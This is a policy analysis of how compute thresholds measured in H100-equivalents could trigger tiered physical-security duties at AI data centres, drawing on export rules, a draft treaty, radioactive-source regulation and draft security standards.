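Even if 16 chips is the right threshold for the treaty, it is too low for a rule that requires guards. At an assumed $30 an hour, staffing two guard posts around the clock costs about $526,000 a year, which is more than the 16 chips cost.

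### Limits based on radiation injury

Security limits for radioactive sources are based on the injuries those sources could cause. For each radioactive substance, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calculated a D-value, the activity that could kill or permanently injure someone if the source were not under control. The IAEA did this calculation for people exposed to the unshielded source and for people who take in scattered material, then used the lower result.

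Category 3 starts at the D-value, Category 2 at 10 times that amount and Category 1 at 1,000 times. Cobalt-60 has a D-value of 0.03 TBq, so Category 2, where American security duties begin, starts at 0.3 TBq, and Category 1 starts at 30 TBq. According to the IAEA's guidance, being close to an unshielded Category 1 source for a few minutes to an hour would probably be fatal. For a Category 2 source, a fatal exposure could take hours to days.

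A computing equivalent would be the capacity that would let an intruder cause a specified serious harm before anyone intervened. The formula for converting operations into chips supplies only the last part of that calculation. Someone would first have to show that a model trained with a certain number of operations can cause the harm. Doctors have records of people injured by known doses of radiation, but there is no similar record linking amounts of training to injuries.

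The link would also have to be recalculated often, because the same 5,000 H100s can produce a more capable model each year. The IAEA's limits can stay in place for decades because a terabecquerel of cobalt-60 does the same damage to the body whenever the exposure happens.

Still, the IAEA set its categories without being able to measure every harm. It left out economic and social disruption because there was no accepted way to quantify and compare them, and it had to choose the multiples of 10 and 1,000 by judgement. A drafter of a compute rule could similarly choose one harm that experts can test for, calculate a limit from it, and state which harms the limit does not account for.

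### What guarding costs and which sites an authority can find

The next table uses the 2025 price of about $31,250 per H100 and the same two guard posts. The last column gives the assessment by Scher and colleagues.

| H100s at the site | Price of the chips | Yearly guarding cost as a share of that price | How hard the site is to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $0.5 million | 105% | Likely to be challenging |
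| 100 | $3.1 million | 17% | Quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 1.7% | Unclear |
| 10,000 | $313 million | 0.17% | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | $3.1 billion | 0.02% | Easy |

Guarding a data centre with 5,000 H100s costs 0.34 percent of the chips' price each year. An operator might resent the expense but would be unlikely to hide a data centre to avoid it.

Facilities above a threshold are harder to count without a register, but an authority can calculate their maximum number by dividing the country's total capacity by the threshold. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) told the Commerce Secretary in a letter that American companies were deploying about 14 million AI chips that year. If each of those counted as one H100, at most 2,800 sites could hold 5,000 or more. The maximum would be 28,000 sites at a threshold of 500, and 875,000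 at a threshold of 16. The true numbers would be far lower because, as Barnett notes, relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power.

Finding sites is easier for a national authority than for a treaty body that has to uncover secret government projects. Scher and colleagues point out that a state can require owners to report their chips, check sales records from makers and distributors, and interview the technicians who build data centres. Treaties have sometimes left out what inspectors could not detect, as the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did with underground nuclear tests.

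An authority with few inspectors could also start with the largest sites. Scher and colleagues suggest, as one option, requiring owners of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents to declare and consolidate their chips within 10 days, and those with more than 10,000 to do so in the following 30 days. They warn that the delay would give states more chances to hide chips. This risk is smaller for a rule that requires owners to guard their chips, because they gain little by hiding them.

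### Existing thresholds on one scale

American export rules offer the most examples of conditions tied to quantity. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three groups of countries. Buyers in the middle group could receive a limited amount each year without a licence. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) gives the limit as 26,900,000 TPP per recipient, the capacity of 1,700 H100s. Exporters using this exception had to notify the government before any shipment of 3,200,000 TPP or more, according to JD Supra. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) gives the default allocation for each country in the group as 790 million TPP, which could double if the country's government made security commitments.

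The same rule tied its largest quantities to security. A company in the middle group could obtain up to 320,000 H100s if it met strict security requirements, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. The government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the exception for small quantities and the authorisation for data centres among the rescinded provisions.

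In March 2026 the Trump administration was considering tiers of its own. The Indian Express' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports* describes a draft that Reuters had seen:

- **Fewer than 1,000 chips.** These installations could still need a licence. To qualify for an exemption, the exporter would have to monitor the chips, and the buyer would have to use software that prevents anyone from linking them into a larger cluster.
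- **Up to 100,000 chips.** The buyer's government would have to give assurances to the US government.
- **Up to 200,000 chips.** American export officials could also visit the site.
- **200,000 chips or more.** The buyer's country might have to invest in American AI data centres or give security guarantees.

Tom's Hardware reports that the draft counted NVIDIA GB300s and applied the highest tier to chips that one entity operates in one country, so splitting them among several sites would not have avoided that tier. The Commerce Department confirmed that it was discussing new rules. But Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), which covers the rule issued that November, does not list tiers by installation size among the changes.

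The table lists these thresholds in order. It counts a GB300 as a B300. The result is a range because the 8-bit method and TPP produce different values.

| Threshold | H100-equivalents | Purpose | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, covered chip cluster | 16 | Monitoring and inspection | Proposal |
| Diffusion rule, notice of a shipment | 202 | Tracking exports | Rescinded |
| November 2026 rule on remote access | 758 | Licence for chips that serve companies from China and other restricted countries | In force |
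| Diffusion rule, yearly limit per recipient | 1,700 | Exemption from licensing | Rescinded |
| March 2026 draft, 1,000 GB300s | 2,300 to 3,400 | Lighter controls below this size | Draft |
| Invented rule | 5,000 | Guarding | Invented |
| Diffusion rule, default allocation per country | 49,900 | Limit on a country's total | Rescinded |
| Executive order and Commerce proposal, 10^20 operations per second | 51,000 to 101,000 | Reporting | Revoked; never finalised |
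| March 2026 draft, 100,000 GB300s | 227,000 to 341,000 | Assurances between governments at sizes up to this | Draft |
| Diffusion rule, validated company | 320,000 | Large exports to buyers that meet security requirements | Rescinded |
| March 2026 draft, 200,000 GB300s | 455,000 to 682,000 | Investment or security guarantees | Draft |

The highest figure is more than 40,000 times the lowest, but this gap may reflect how burdensome each duty is rather than different views of the danger, since filling in a form is far less burdensome than negotiating between governments. A drafter who copied one of these numbers into a guarding rule would be using a threshold chosen for a different duty.

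The November rule is still a useful comparison for chip theft. Its stated aim, quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, is to hinder companies from countries of concern in training advanced models. Running at half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, 758 H100s would complete 10^24 operations in 15 days, though 5 × 10^26 would take them 21 years. A government that requires a licence before a Chinese company can use that much capacity has some reason to protect stocks of the same size from smugglers, even if it requires full-time guards only at a higher threshold.

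### Sites just below the line

A single threshold creates a sudden jump in cost. An operator with 625 eight-chip H100 servers has exactly 5,000 H100s and needs no guards. The chips in one more server cost about $250,000, but adding that server would also require guards, at $526,000 a year. Many operators would stop at 625 servers, leaving their halls unguarded but almost as attractive to an intruder as guarded halls with 626.

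Lawyers already advise clients to plan around such thresholds. Morrison Foerster tells companies with several data centres to assess whether the November rule adds their sites together, and whether to separate computing for restricted customers from the rest.

Tiers make each jump in cost smaller. Suppose the invented rule had additional thresholds at 500 and 50,000 H100-equivalents, and the measures required from 500 upwards cost $150,000 a year. If those measures counted towards the higher standard, an operator crossing 5,000 would pay an extra $376,000 a year rather than the full $526,000. Hall 1 and Site B, which have no duties under the single threshold because each has only about 4,000 H100-equivalents, would have to take the measures required from 500 upwards.

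But each extra threshold needs its own justification, and operators can keep sites just below it. Two or three widely spaced thresholds are probably enough. Wide spacing also means that a dispute about measurement will seldom move a site by more than one tier. For example, a hall with 1,500 B300s counts as 5,120 H100-equivalents by TPP but 3,410 by 8-bit speed.

The law needs an exact number so that operators know whether they are above or below it, but that doesn't mean the right threshold is known precisely. The Diffusion Rule's 26,900,000 TPP is just 1,700 H100s multiplied by 15,824 TPP each and rounded, though it looks like the result of a detailed calculation. Estimates of yearly progress in training methods range from threefold to sixtyfold, so no evidence could distinguish a threshold of 5,000 from one of 4,700, and a round number makes that uncertainty clear.

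The authority can make a threshold less abrupt by requiring operators above 90 percent of it to submit a chip list and announce planned purchases. This would be a small burden for an operator with 4,500 H100-equivalents, and it would warn the authority before the operator crossed the threshold.

### Better algorithms and cheaper chips

Progress in training methods is a reason to lower the threshold over time. If the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a threshold of 5,000 would have to drop to 1,667 after one year, 556 after two and 185 after three to prevent the same harm. If it falls by a factor of 60, the threshold would have to drop to 83 after one year. Barnett warns that lower limits make tracking harder and more intrusive, and that governing AI through computing power would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card could train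 a catastrophically dangerous model.

Falling chip prices, by contrast, are a reason to raise the threshold. At the rental prices collected by the Institute for Progress, the money that rents 2,300 H100-equivalents in A100 servers would rent about 5,140 in B200 servers. A company could therefore cross the threshold by replacing old hardware without spending more. As capacity gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more businesses, including smaller ones, guards cost more relative to the chips they protect, and a stolen H100-equivalent is worth less to a thief. A drafter who cares mainly about theft would raise the threshold to keep the protected value roughly constant.

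Improved defences could also justify a higher threshold. If software companies fix the weaknesses that a type of model can exploit, a thief who trains such a model can do less damage. Scher and colleagues doubt this will happen quickly enough, since attackers may have dangerous models before defenders finish strengthening their systems.

For a rule meant to prevent misuse of the machines, the case for lowering the threshold is stronger at first. Even if chips cost half as much, guards at a site with 5,000 H100-equivalents would cost less than 0.7 percent of the hardware's price each year, so the threshold could go lower. Near 1,000, the share would be 3.4 percent, and it is unclear how reliably an authority could find undeclared sites. The threshold for requiring guards should probably not go below roughly that level. If misuse becomes possible with far fewer chips, more guards will not solve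 the problem, and the authority will have to rely on protecting model weights and regulating training.

### Three ways to revise the number

The simplest method is to set review dates in the law. Operators can plan for them, and the authority cannot postpone an awkward decision indefinitely. But if computing needs fall threefold each year, a threshold reviewed every two years would be nine times too high by the end of each period. An automatic yearly cut would avoid the delay, but legislators would have to write one rate of progress into the law while estimates of that rate differ by a factor of 20.

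Alternatively, legislators can let a technical body act quickly. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body can immediately change the training limits or the size at which a cluster is covered if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, approves it. Either country can veto the change.

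The 30-day limit prevents an unelected official from rewriting the treaty, but it is poorly suited to physical security. An operator could spend most of that time hiring guards and then learn that the change had lapsed. Temporary powers should cover only measures that an operator can adopt and drop cheaply, such as reporting its chips or restricting visitors.

BIS also acted quickly, but with less restraint, on the November 2026 export rule. It issued an interim final rule that took effect on publication and gave the public 60 days to comment afterwards. Morrison Foerster describes the threshold and the method of adding sites together as key issues for those comments. Unlike a change under the draft treaty, the rule does not lapse after 30 days. Data centres that already served restricted customers above the limit had 90 days to get a licence.

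The third method ties the threshold to something that changes. In an August 2025 letter, the House Select Committee on the CCP proposed a "rolling technical threshold" for chip sales to China. American companies could sell chips that were at most slightly better than the best China could make in commercial quantities. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would define the limit by total processing performance, performance density, connection speed and memory bandwidth, using a yearly assessment by US intelligence agencies. A second limit would keep China's total computing power at or below 10 percent of America's, to stop buyers from getting around the first by purchasing huge numbers of permitted chips. BIS (2026) chose fixed figures instead when it relaxed its policy on chips such as the H200 in January 2026.

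The proposal concerns individual chips and a country's total, so a guarding rule would need a different reference point. A good one would be the smallest amount of computing known to have produced a model that passes a specified test of dangerous capability. If that amount fell from 3 × 10^24 operations to 10^24, and the authority still expected operators to detect an intruder within seven days, the threshold would fall from about 5,000 H100-equivalents to 1,670. Tying the threshold to the largest AI clusters would be a mistake, because the threshold would rise as companies built bigger sites, even though smaller ones were becoming more dangerous.

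That calculation depends on developers disclosing how much computing they used, and on a test that remains meaningful. The authority should therefore publish the evidence on a fixed date each year and let operators challenge it. If a lower threshold brings new sites under the guarding duty, their operators would need time to build and hire, perhaps a year. The cheaper temporary measures would apply in the meantime.

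## Matching protective measures to the tiers

The hypothetical rule now has three tiers, starting at 500, 5,000 and 50,000 H100-equivalents. It still has to specify what operators in each tier must build, whom they must vet and what they must keep counting.

### Detection, delay and response

Physical protection has four functions. Lights, fences and visible guards deter some intruders. Sensors and staff detect those who still try. Walls, locks and distance delay them, and guards or police respond by stopping them before they finish. Deterrence is hard to measure, so a rule has to rely mainly on the other three.

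Delay only counts once somebody knows about the intruder, so the condition for stopping thieves is:

delay remaining after detection > time to check the alarm + time for responders to arrive

Suppose thieves want to steal servers from Hall 1 in the invented case. Staff need two minutes to check an alarm on camera, and responders need another 13 to arrive, for a total of 15 minutes.

| Step | Minutes the step takes | Minutes until the thieves leave, if the alarm sounds as the step begins |
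|---|---|---|
| Cut the fence and cross the yard | 2 | 20 |
| Force the lobby door | 3 | 18 |
| Force the hall door | 5 | 15 |
| Load the servers | 10 | 10 |

With an alarm on the fence, the responders arrive with five minutes to spare. If the only sensor is inside the hall, they arrive five minutes late, even though the doors are just as strong. Moving the sensor to the fence gains as much time as strengthening the doors enough to delay intruders by another ten minutes.

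The same site protects model weights poorly, because a thief needs one minute to pull a data drive out of a server and is gone 11 minutes after the fence alarm. The operator would need stronger doors, responders on site, or encrypted drives that a thief can't read. A rule should make the operator show, in timed exercises, that delay exceeds response time for each asset it protects, because a fixed number of minutes could be too strict for one asset and too lax for another.

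### Four models and their triggers

A drafter could take duties from four existing texts. BIS's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* (VEU stands for validated end user) set conditions for companies that wanted to install large numbers of American chips abroad. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) is a draft, numbered SP 800-239, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes protection against the strongest state attackers. Part 37 covers radioactive material.

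| Text | Trigger | Do the duties rise with quantity? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS guidelines | The company's status as a validated end user | No, every validated data centre has the same physical duties | Authorisation rescinded |
| Guo and Tomlinson | None | No | Voluntary draft |
| Thiergart and colleagues | A model that its developer designates as needing the highest protection | No | Voluntary draft |
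| Part 37 | Enough radioactive material behind one barrier | Yes, in two categories | In force |

BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) extended an existing programme for trusted buyers to cover data centres. The AI Diffusion Rule added the BIS guidelines to the export regulations in January 2025, as Supplement No. 10 to Part 748. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, and its head told staff not to enforce it, according to Reed Smith (2025).

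The text was nevertheless still in the regulations in August 2026. BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026). After a ruling by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, the law firm Pillsbury advised exporters that the unenforced rule was still in effect and warned that the government had five years to bring a case.

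The November 2026 rescission covered the data centre authorisation and settled most of this. Supplement No. 10 no longer imposes duties, but drafters can use it as a model. Pillsbury had expected that a rescission could bring back earlier rules, so it is uncertain whether the 2024 version of the programme has returned.

NIST's draft is less useful for setting a guarding rule than its title suggests, because Guo and Tomlinson limit it to the computing environment. They leave the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and personnel to a separate initiative. Any NIST specifications for fences and guards at AI facilities would have to come from that initiative. Wiley Rein's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) points out that earlier voluntary NIST publications became requirements for government contractors, and this one may too.

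### Barriers, alarms and police

The short physical security clauses of the BIS guidelines state "No windows permitted in server core areas" and require compliance with three sections of the US military's construction criteria. Every validated data centre also needed either a "24/7/365 roving guard patrol" or a perimeter intrusion detection system "with a 15-minute response time". It is unclear whether the 15 minutes also apply to a patrol. The guidelines also incorporate by reference a control from NIST's general security catalogue that puts guards at selected entry points around the clock.

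A fifteen-minute response would be fast enough to stop the server thieves at Site A but too slow to stop the thief with the drive. The guidelines set no matching figure for how long a site must delay intruders, so two data centres could both comply and still differ greatly in what they could stop.

Thiergart and colleagues borrow a better rule from the standards for rooms where American intelligence agencies keep secret material. Responders must arrive within five minutes if the material is out in the open, and within 15 if it is in an approved container, because the container delays an intruder. Weights in the memory of running servers are arguably out in the open, so a hall that uses them needs the five-minute response.

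Part 37 sets no times at all, and says only that detection and the call for armed police must happen "without delay". Several of its supporting duties would transfer well to an AI facility:

- Alarms must keep working when the main power fails, or the loss of monitoring must itself raise an alarm and bring a response.
- The backup communication line must not be open to the same failures as the main one.
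- The licence holder must describe the site to the local police and coordinate with them at least once a year.
- If the police decline or haven't replied within 60 days, the licence holder has three business days to tell the NRC.

The last duty matters because an operator's timing may depend on police who have never agreed to come. Part 37 also grades a duty by quantity. A holder of Category 1 material must immediately detect any attempt to remove it, while a holder of Category 2 material may check weekly that it is still there.

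### People with permission to enter

Locks and fences do not delay people who are authorized to enter. The BIS guidelines required a vetting plan for "all individuals granted access to the VEU data center facility or corresponding systems". Before letting anyone in unescorted, the company had to check American sanctions lists and exclude people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another restricted country. Former employees of companies based in those countries needed extra vetting.

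These checks look for foreign ties, so they would probably miss a technician with gambling debts who sells chips to whoever pays. Part 37 is broader, because it requires fingerprints, a criminal records check and a judgement by a named official that the person is trustworthy. It allows unescorted access only to people whose jobs require it. Licence holders have up to seven working days to withdraw access from someone who no longer needs it, which is too long for a dismissed technician when a company can cancel a badge in minutes.

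Thiergart and colleagues propose the strictest measures. They require two people with the highest clearance to be present at all times in the most sensitive areas, and the company to rescreen everyone with that clearance every 13 months. At the wage assumed earlier for guards, keeping a second person in one room around the clock would cost about $263,000 a year. Even with these measures, they doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough against a hostile state, and they list government help as an open question.

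### Rooms that hold model weights

The Foundation for American Innovation found that common data centre standards do not define model weights and checkpoints as critical assets and lack shared terms for events such as the theft of a model. Outside classified sites, the standards rarely call for enough protection against emanations, the radio signals that equipment gives off and a nearby spy might read. As a stopgap, the foundation recommends starting with NIST's controls for high-impact systems and adding measures for AI hardware.

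Under the BIS guidelines, storing model weights triggered security requirements however few chips a facility had. Outside a list of allied countries, a validated company could store the weights of an advanced closed model only in a facility that met the guidelines' physical, cyber and personnel standards. The weights had to be on devices that no other organisation used. If a connection was fast enough for someone to extract the model within six months, the company had to restrict that connection to a narrow, well-defined interface.

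Copying the one-terabyte model considered earlier would take six months at about 63 kilobytes per second. Almost any office internet connection is faster than that.

The attackers in RAND's five security levels run from amateurs at level 1, through professional hackers and criminal groups, to the most determined operations of the leading cyber powers at level 5. Thiergart and colleagues picture the last of these as a thousand experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Their standard, which covers only level 5, divides a site into three kinds of area:

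- Black Zones have no network path to protected information.
- Red Zones contain all equipment on the protected network. They have continuous walls, floors and ceilings, radio shielding, no wireless devices, and entrances with two interlocking doors that let nobody slip in behind a colleague.
- Weight Enclaves are separate networks inside the Red Zones for the machines that use the weights directly. They run only approved and signed software.

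Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how fast data can leave, so an intruder who defeats every other measure would still take too long to copy the model. A limit of 63 kilobytes per second allows about 16,000 tokens of text per second, at four bytes per token. That could serve a few hundred researchers at once but not a popular chatbot.

The standard would also stop Sites A and B from training one model together over a network link. Each enclave has to be inside a single facility, and the company may not connect two enclaves by network. The company must move large amounts of data on encrypted drives, perhaps once a day. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make training across several sites infeasible, and ask whether anyone can secure a long-distance link well enough to relax the rule. They also leave open whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, and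 how far Red Zones may share power and cooling.

Under the standard, the company's own security chief certifies that a site complies. The standard also leaves open how much that certificate is worth compared with a government's, and this question matters more for regulation. A legal duty should require an outside assessment, as the BIS guidelines did each year for their computer security controls.

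### An illustrative set of duties

The next table is an illustration, not a proposal from any of these sources. Each tier includes the measures of the tier below it, and the measures that protect model weights apply to a site of any size.

| Area | Tier 1: 500 to 5,000 H100-equivalents | Tier 2: above 5,000 | Tier 3: above 50,000 | Any site with protected weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers | Locked hall, closed above the ceiling and below the floor | Outer fence and interlocking doors | Vehicle barriers and separately locked halls | Separate locked room or enclave |
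| Detection | Monitored door alarms with backup power | Sensors at the fence and inside the hall | Immediate alarm when a server leaves its rack | Alarm on any drive removal or unusual outgoing traffic |
| Response | Yearly coordination with police | Two guard posts around the clock and timed exercises | Response team on site and tests by outsiders | Response faster than the removal of a drive, or encrypted drives |
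| People | Access list and identity checks | Background checks before unescorted entry | Two people present in sensitive areas | Background checks and approval by two people for any copy |
| Stock | Weekly seal check and full count twice a year | Full count every three months | Continuous electronic count and random inspections | Record of every drive that has held the weights |

The operator in the invented case would have the following duties:

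| Location | Relevant total | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Site A, if the lobby door is the only lock | 5,893 | Tier 2 |
| Site A, if adequate barriers separate the halls | 4,000 and 1,893 | Tier 1 for each hall |
| Site B | 3,966 | Tier 1 |
| Control rooms, if one team runs both sites | 9,859 | Tier 2 standard for the control rooms |
| Any site that holds or can fetch a full copy of protected weights | Not relevant | Weight measures |

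The operator would pay $676,000 a year with a shared lobby lock and at most $450,000 after separating the halls, based on the costs assumed earlier of $526,000 a year for Tier 2 and $150,000 for each Tier 1 location. These figures exclude the control rooms and the measures to protect model weights. If both sites train a secret model, protecting the weights could easily be the most expensive item.

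Tier 1 requirements are deliberately light. A company with 600 H100-equivalents can probably afford alarms, a good door and an accurate list of its chips, but it would struggle to pay for a guard force. A requirement that small companies cannot afford gives them a reason to hide their chips.

### Serial numbers, spares and retired chips

A site's tier is only as reliable as its chip count. The BIS guidelines required a full account of each facility's chips every February and August, including chips that had arrived but were not yet installed, and an explanation for any that the company had lost, damaged, moved or resold. The inventory should also list each accelerator's serial number and exact position, because a thief can replace a working H100 with a dead one without changing a count by type.

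Management software can usually read the serial numbers of running accelerators every few minutes, but an intruder who controls that software may be able to falsify the readings. Inspectors should therefore check some chips by hand. If 40 of Hall 1's 4,000 H100s were missing or swapped, a random sample of 300 would have about a 96 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only eight were missing, the chance would drop to 46 percent. Because sampling can easily miss a small theft, the weekly check of numbered seals on the racks is also worth doing.

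Repairs provide the best cover for theft. Guo and Tomlinson note that hardware in large AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly. If Hall 1 replaces one chip in a hundred each month, forty chips leave the hall legitimately, and few people would notice two more. A technician could steal $750,000 worth of hardware a year by writing off two working H100s a month.

Staff could steal working chips by reporting them as broken, so the operator can have one person declare a chip broken and another remove it. The operator should also match every outgoing serial number to a receipt from the repairer, buyer or recycler, and keep the chip in the facility's total until that receipt arrives. Spare chips should be kept in the same locked area and on the same list as installed chips.

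Drives that have held protected weights need stricter treatment than chips. Hall 1's 500 servers contain 4,000 data drives, and each drive could store three copies of the one-terabyte model. Returning a faulty drive to its maker under warranty could give the model to someone outside the operator's control. The operator should destroy such drives on site, with a witness.

Incoming equipment also carries risks. According to Guo and Tomlinson, malicious changes to firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls hardware, can survive reinstalling the operating system and replacing the disk. An operator that accepts repaired or second-hand servers should check their firmware before connecting them.

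### Chips in transit

The lorry considered earlier carries 304 H100s worth about $9.5 million, more than many burglars could take from a guarded hall, but it falls below the Tier 1 threshold of 500 H100-equivalents. Shipments therefore need a lower threshold than buildings, perhaps a few dozen H100-equivalents.

Under the BIS guidelines, the data centre company was responsible for its chips in transit. It had to agree a shipment plan with the chip supplier, use approved carriers, record who held the goods at each stage and inspect them on arrival. But it had 30 days to report a theft or loss, long enough for smugglers to fly the chips to another continent and have them running.

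Part 37 is much faster:

1. The sender and receiver agree on a latest arrival time, which for a Category 2 shipment may be no more than six hours after the expected time.
2. If the shipment has not arrived by then, the receiver tells the sender, who investigates immediately.
3. Once the sender concludes that the material is missing, it has four hours to notify the NRC.

For Category 1 shipments by road, a control centre tracks the vehicle's position around the clock, and the sender must report a loss within one hour. Part 37 also normally requires the licence holder to disable an unattended vehicle containing a mobile radioactive device by some means other than removing the ignition key. Chip shipments could follow the Category 2 procedure at little extra cost, since many carriers already track valuable parcels.

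### Recounting and signs of a wrong tier

Counting twice a year would miss an upgrade that changes a hall's tier in a few weeks. Suppose the operator replaces Hall 2's A100 servers with NVIDIA B200 servers and keeps the same electricity supply. The hall would have room for about 340 new servers, which would raise its total from 1,893 to about 6,200 H100-equivalents. It would pass 5,000 with roughly the 246th server. The operator should calculate the new total when it orders the equipment and have the Tier 2 measures working before that server arrives. It should also recount when it adds a door or merges badge systems, or when a chip's official value is revised.

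An authority cannot inspect every site often, but some signs suggest that a declared tier is wrong:

- **Electricity.** Hall 1's servers should draw at most 5.1 megawatts. A steady 7 megawatts would suggest about 5,500 H100s. A low reading proves little, because the machines may be idle.
- **Deliveries.** The maker's sales records show more chips going to the site than the register does.
- **Repairs.** A serial number turns up at a repair centre from a site that never declared it.
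- **Write-offs.** One hall reports far more dead chips than similar halls elsewhere.
- **Access.** A badge log shows the same technician opening two halls that the operator counts separately.
- **Services.** A site that has declared no protected weights answers customers' questions with a model that its developer keeps secret.

Most of these have innocent explanations, such as a cooling system that uses a lot of power or a faulty batch of chips, so they justify a visit but not a penalty. An inspector should also be willing to move a site down a tier when its chips are gone, because an operator still paying to guard an empty hall has little reason to report the next change promptly.
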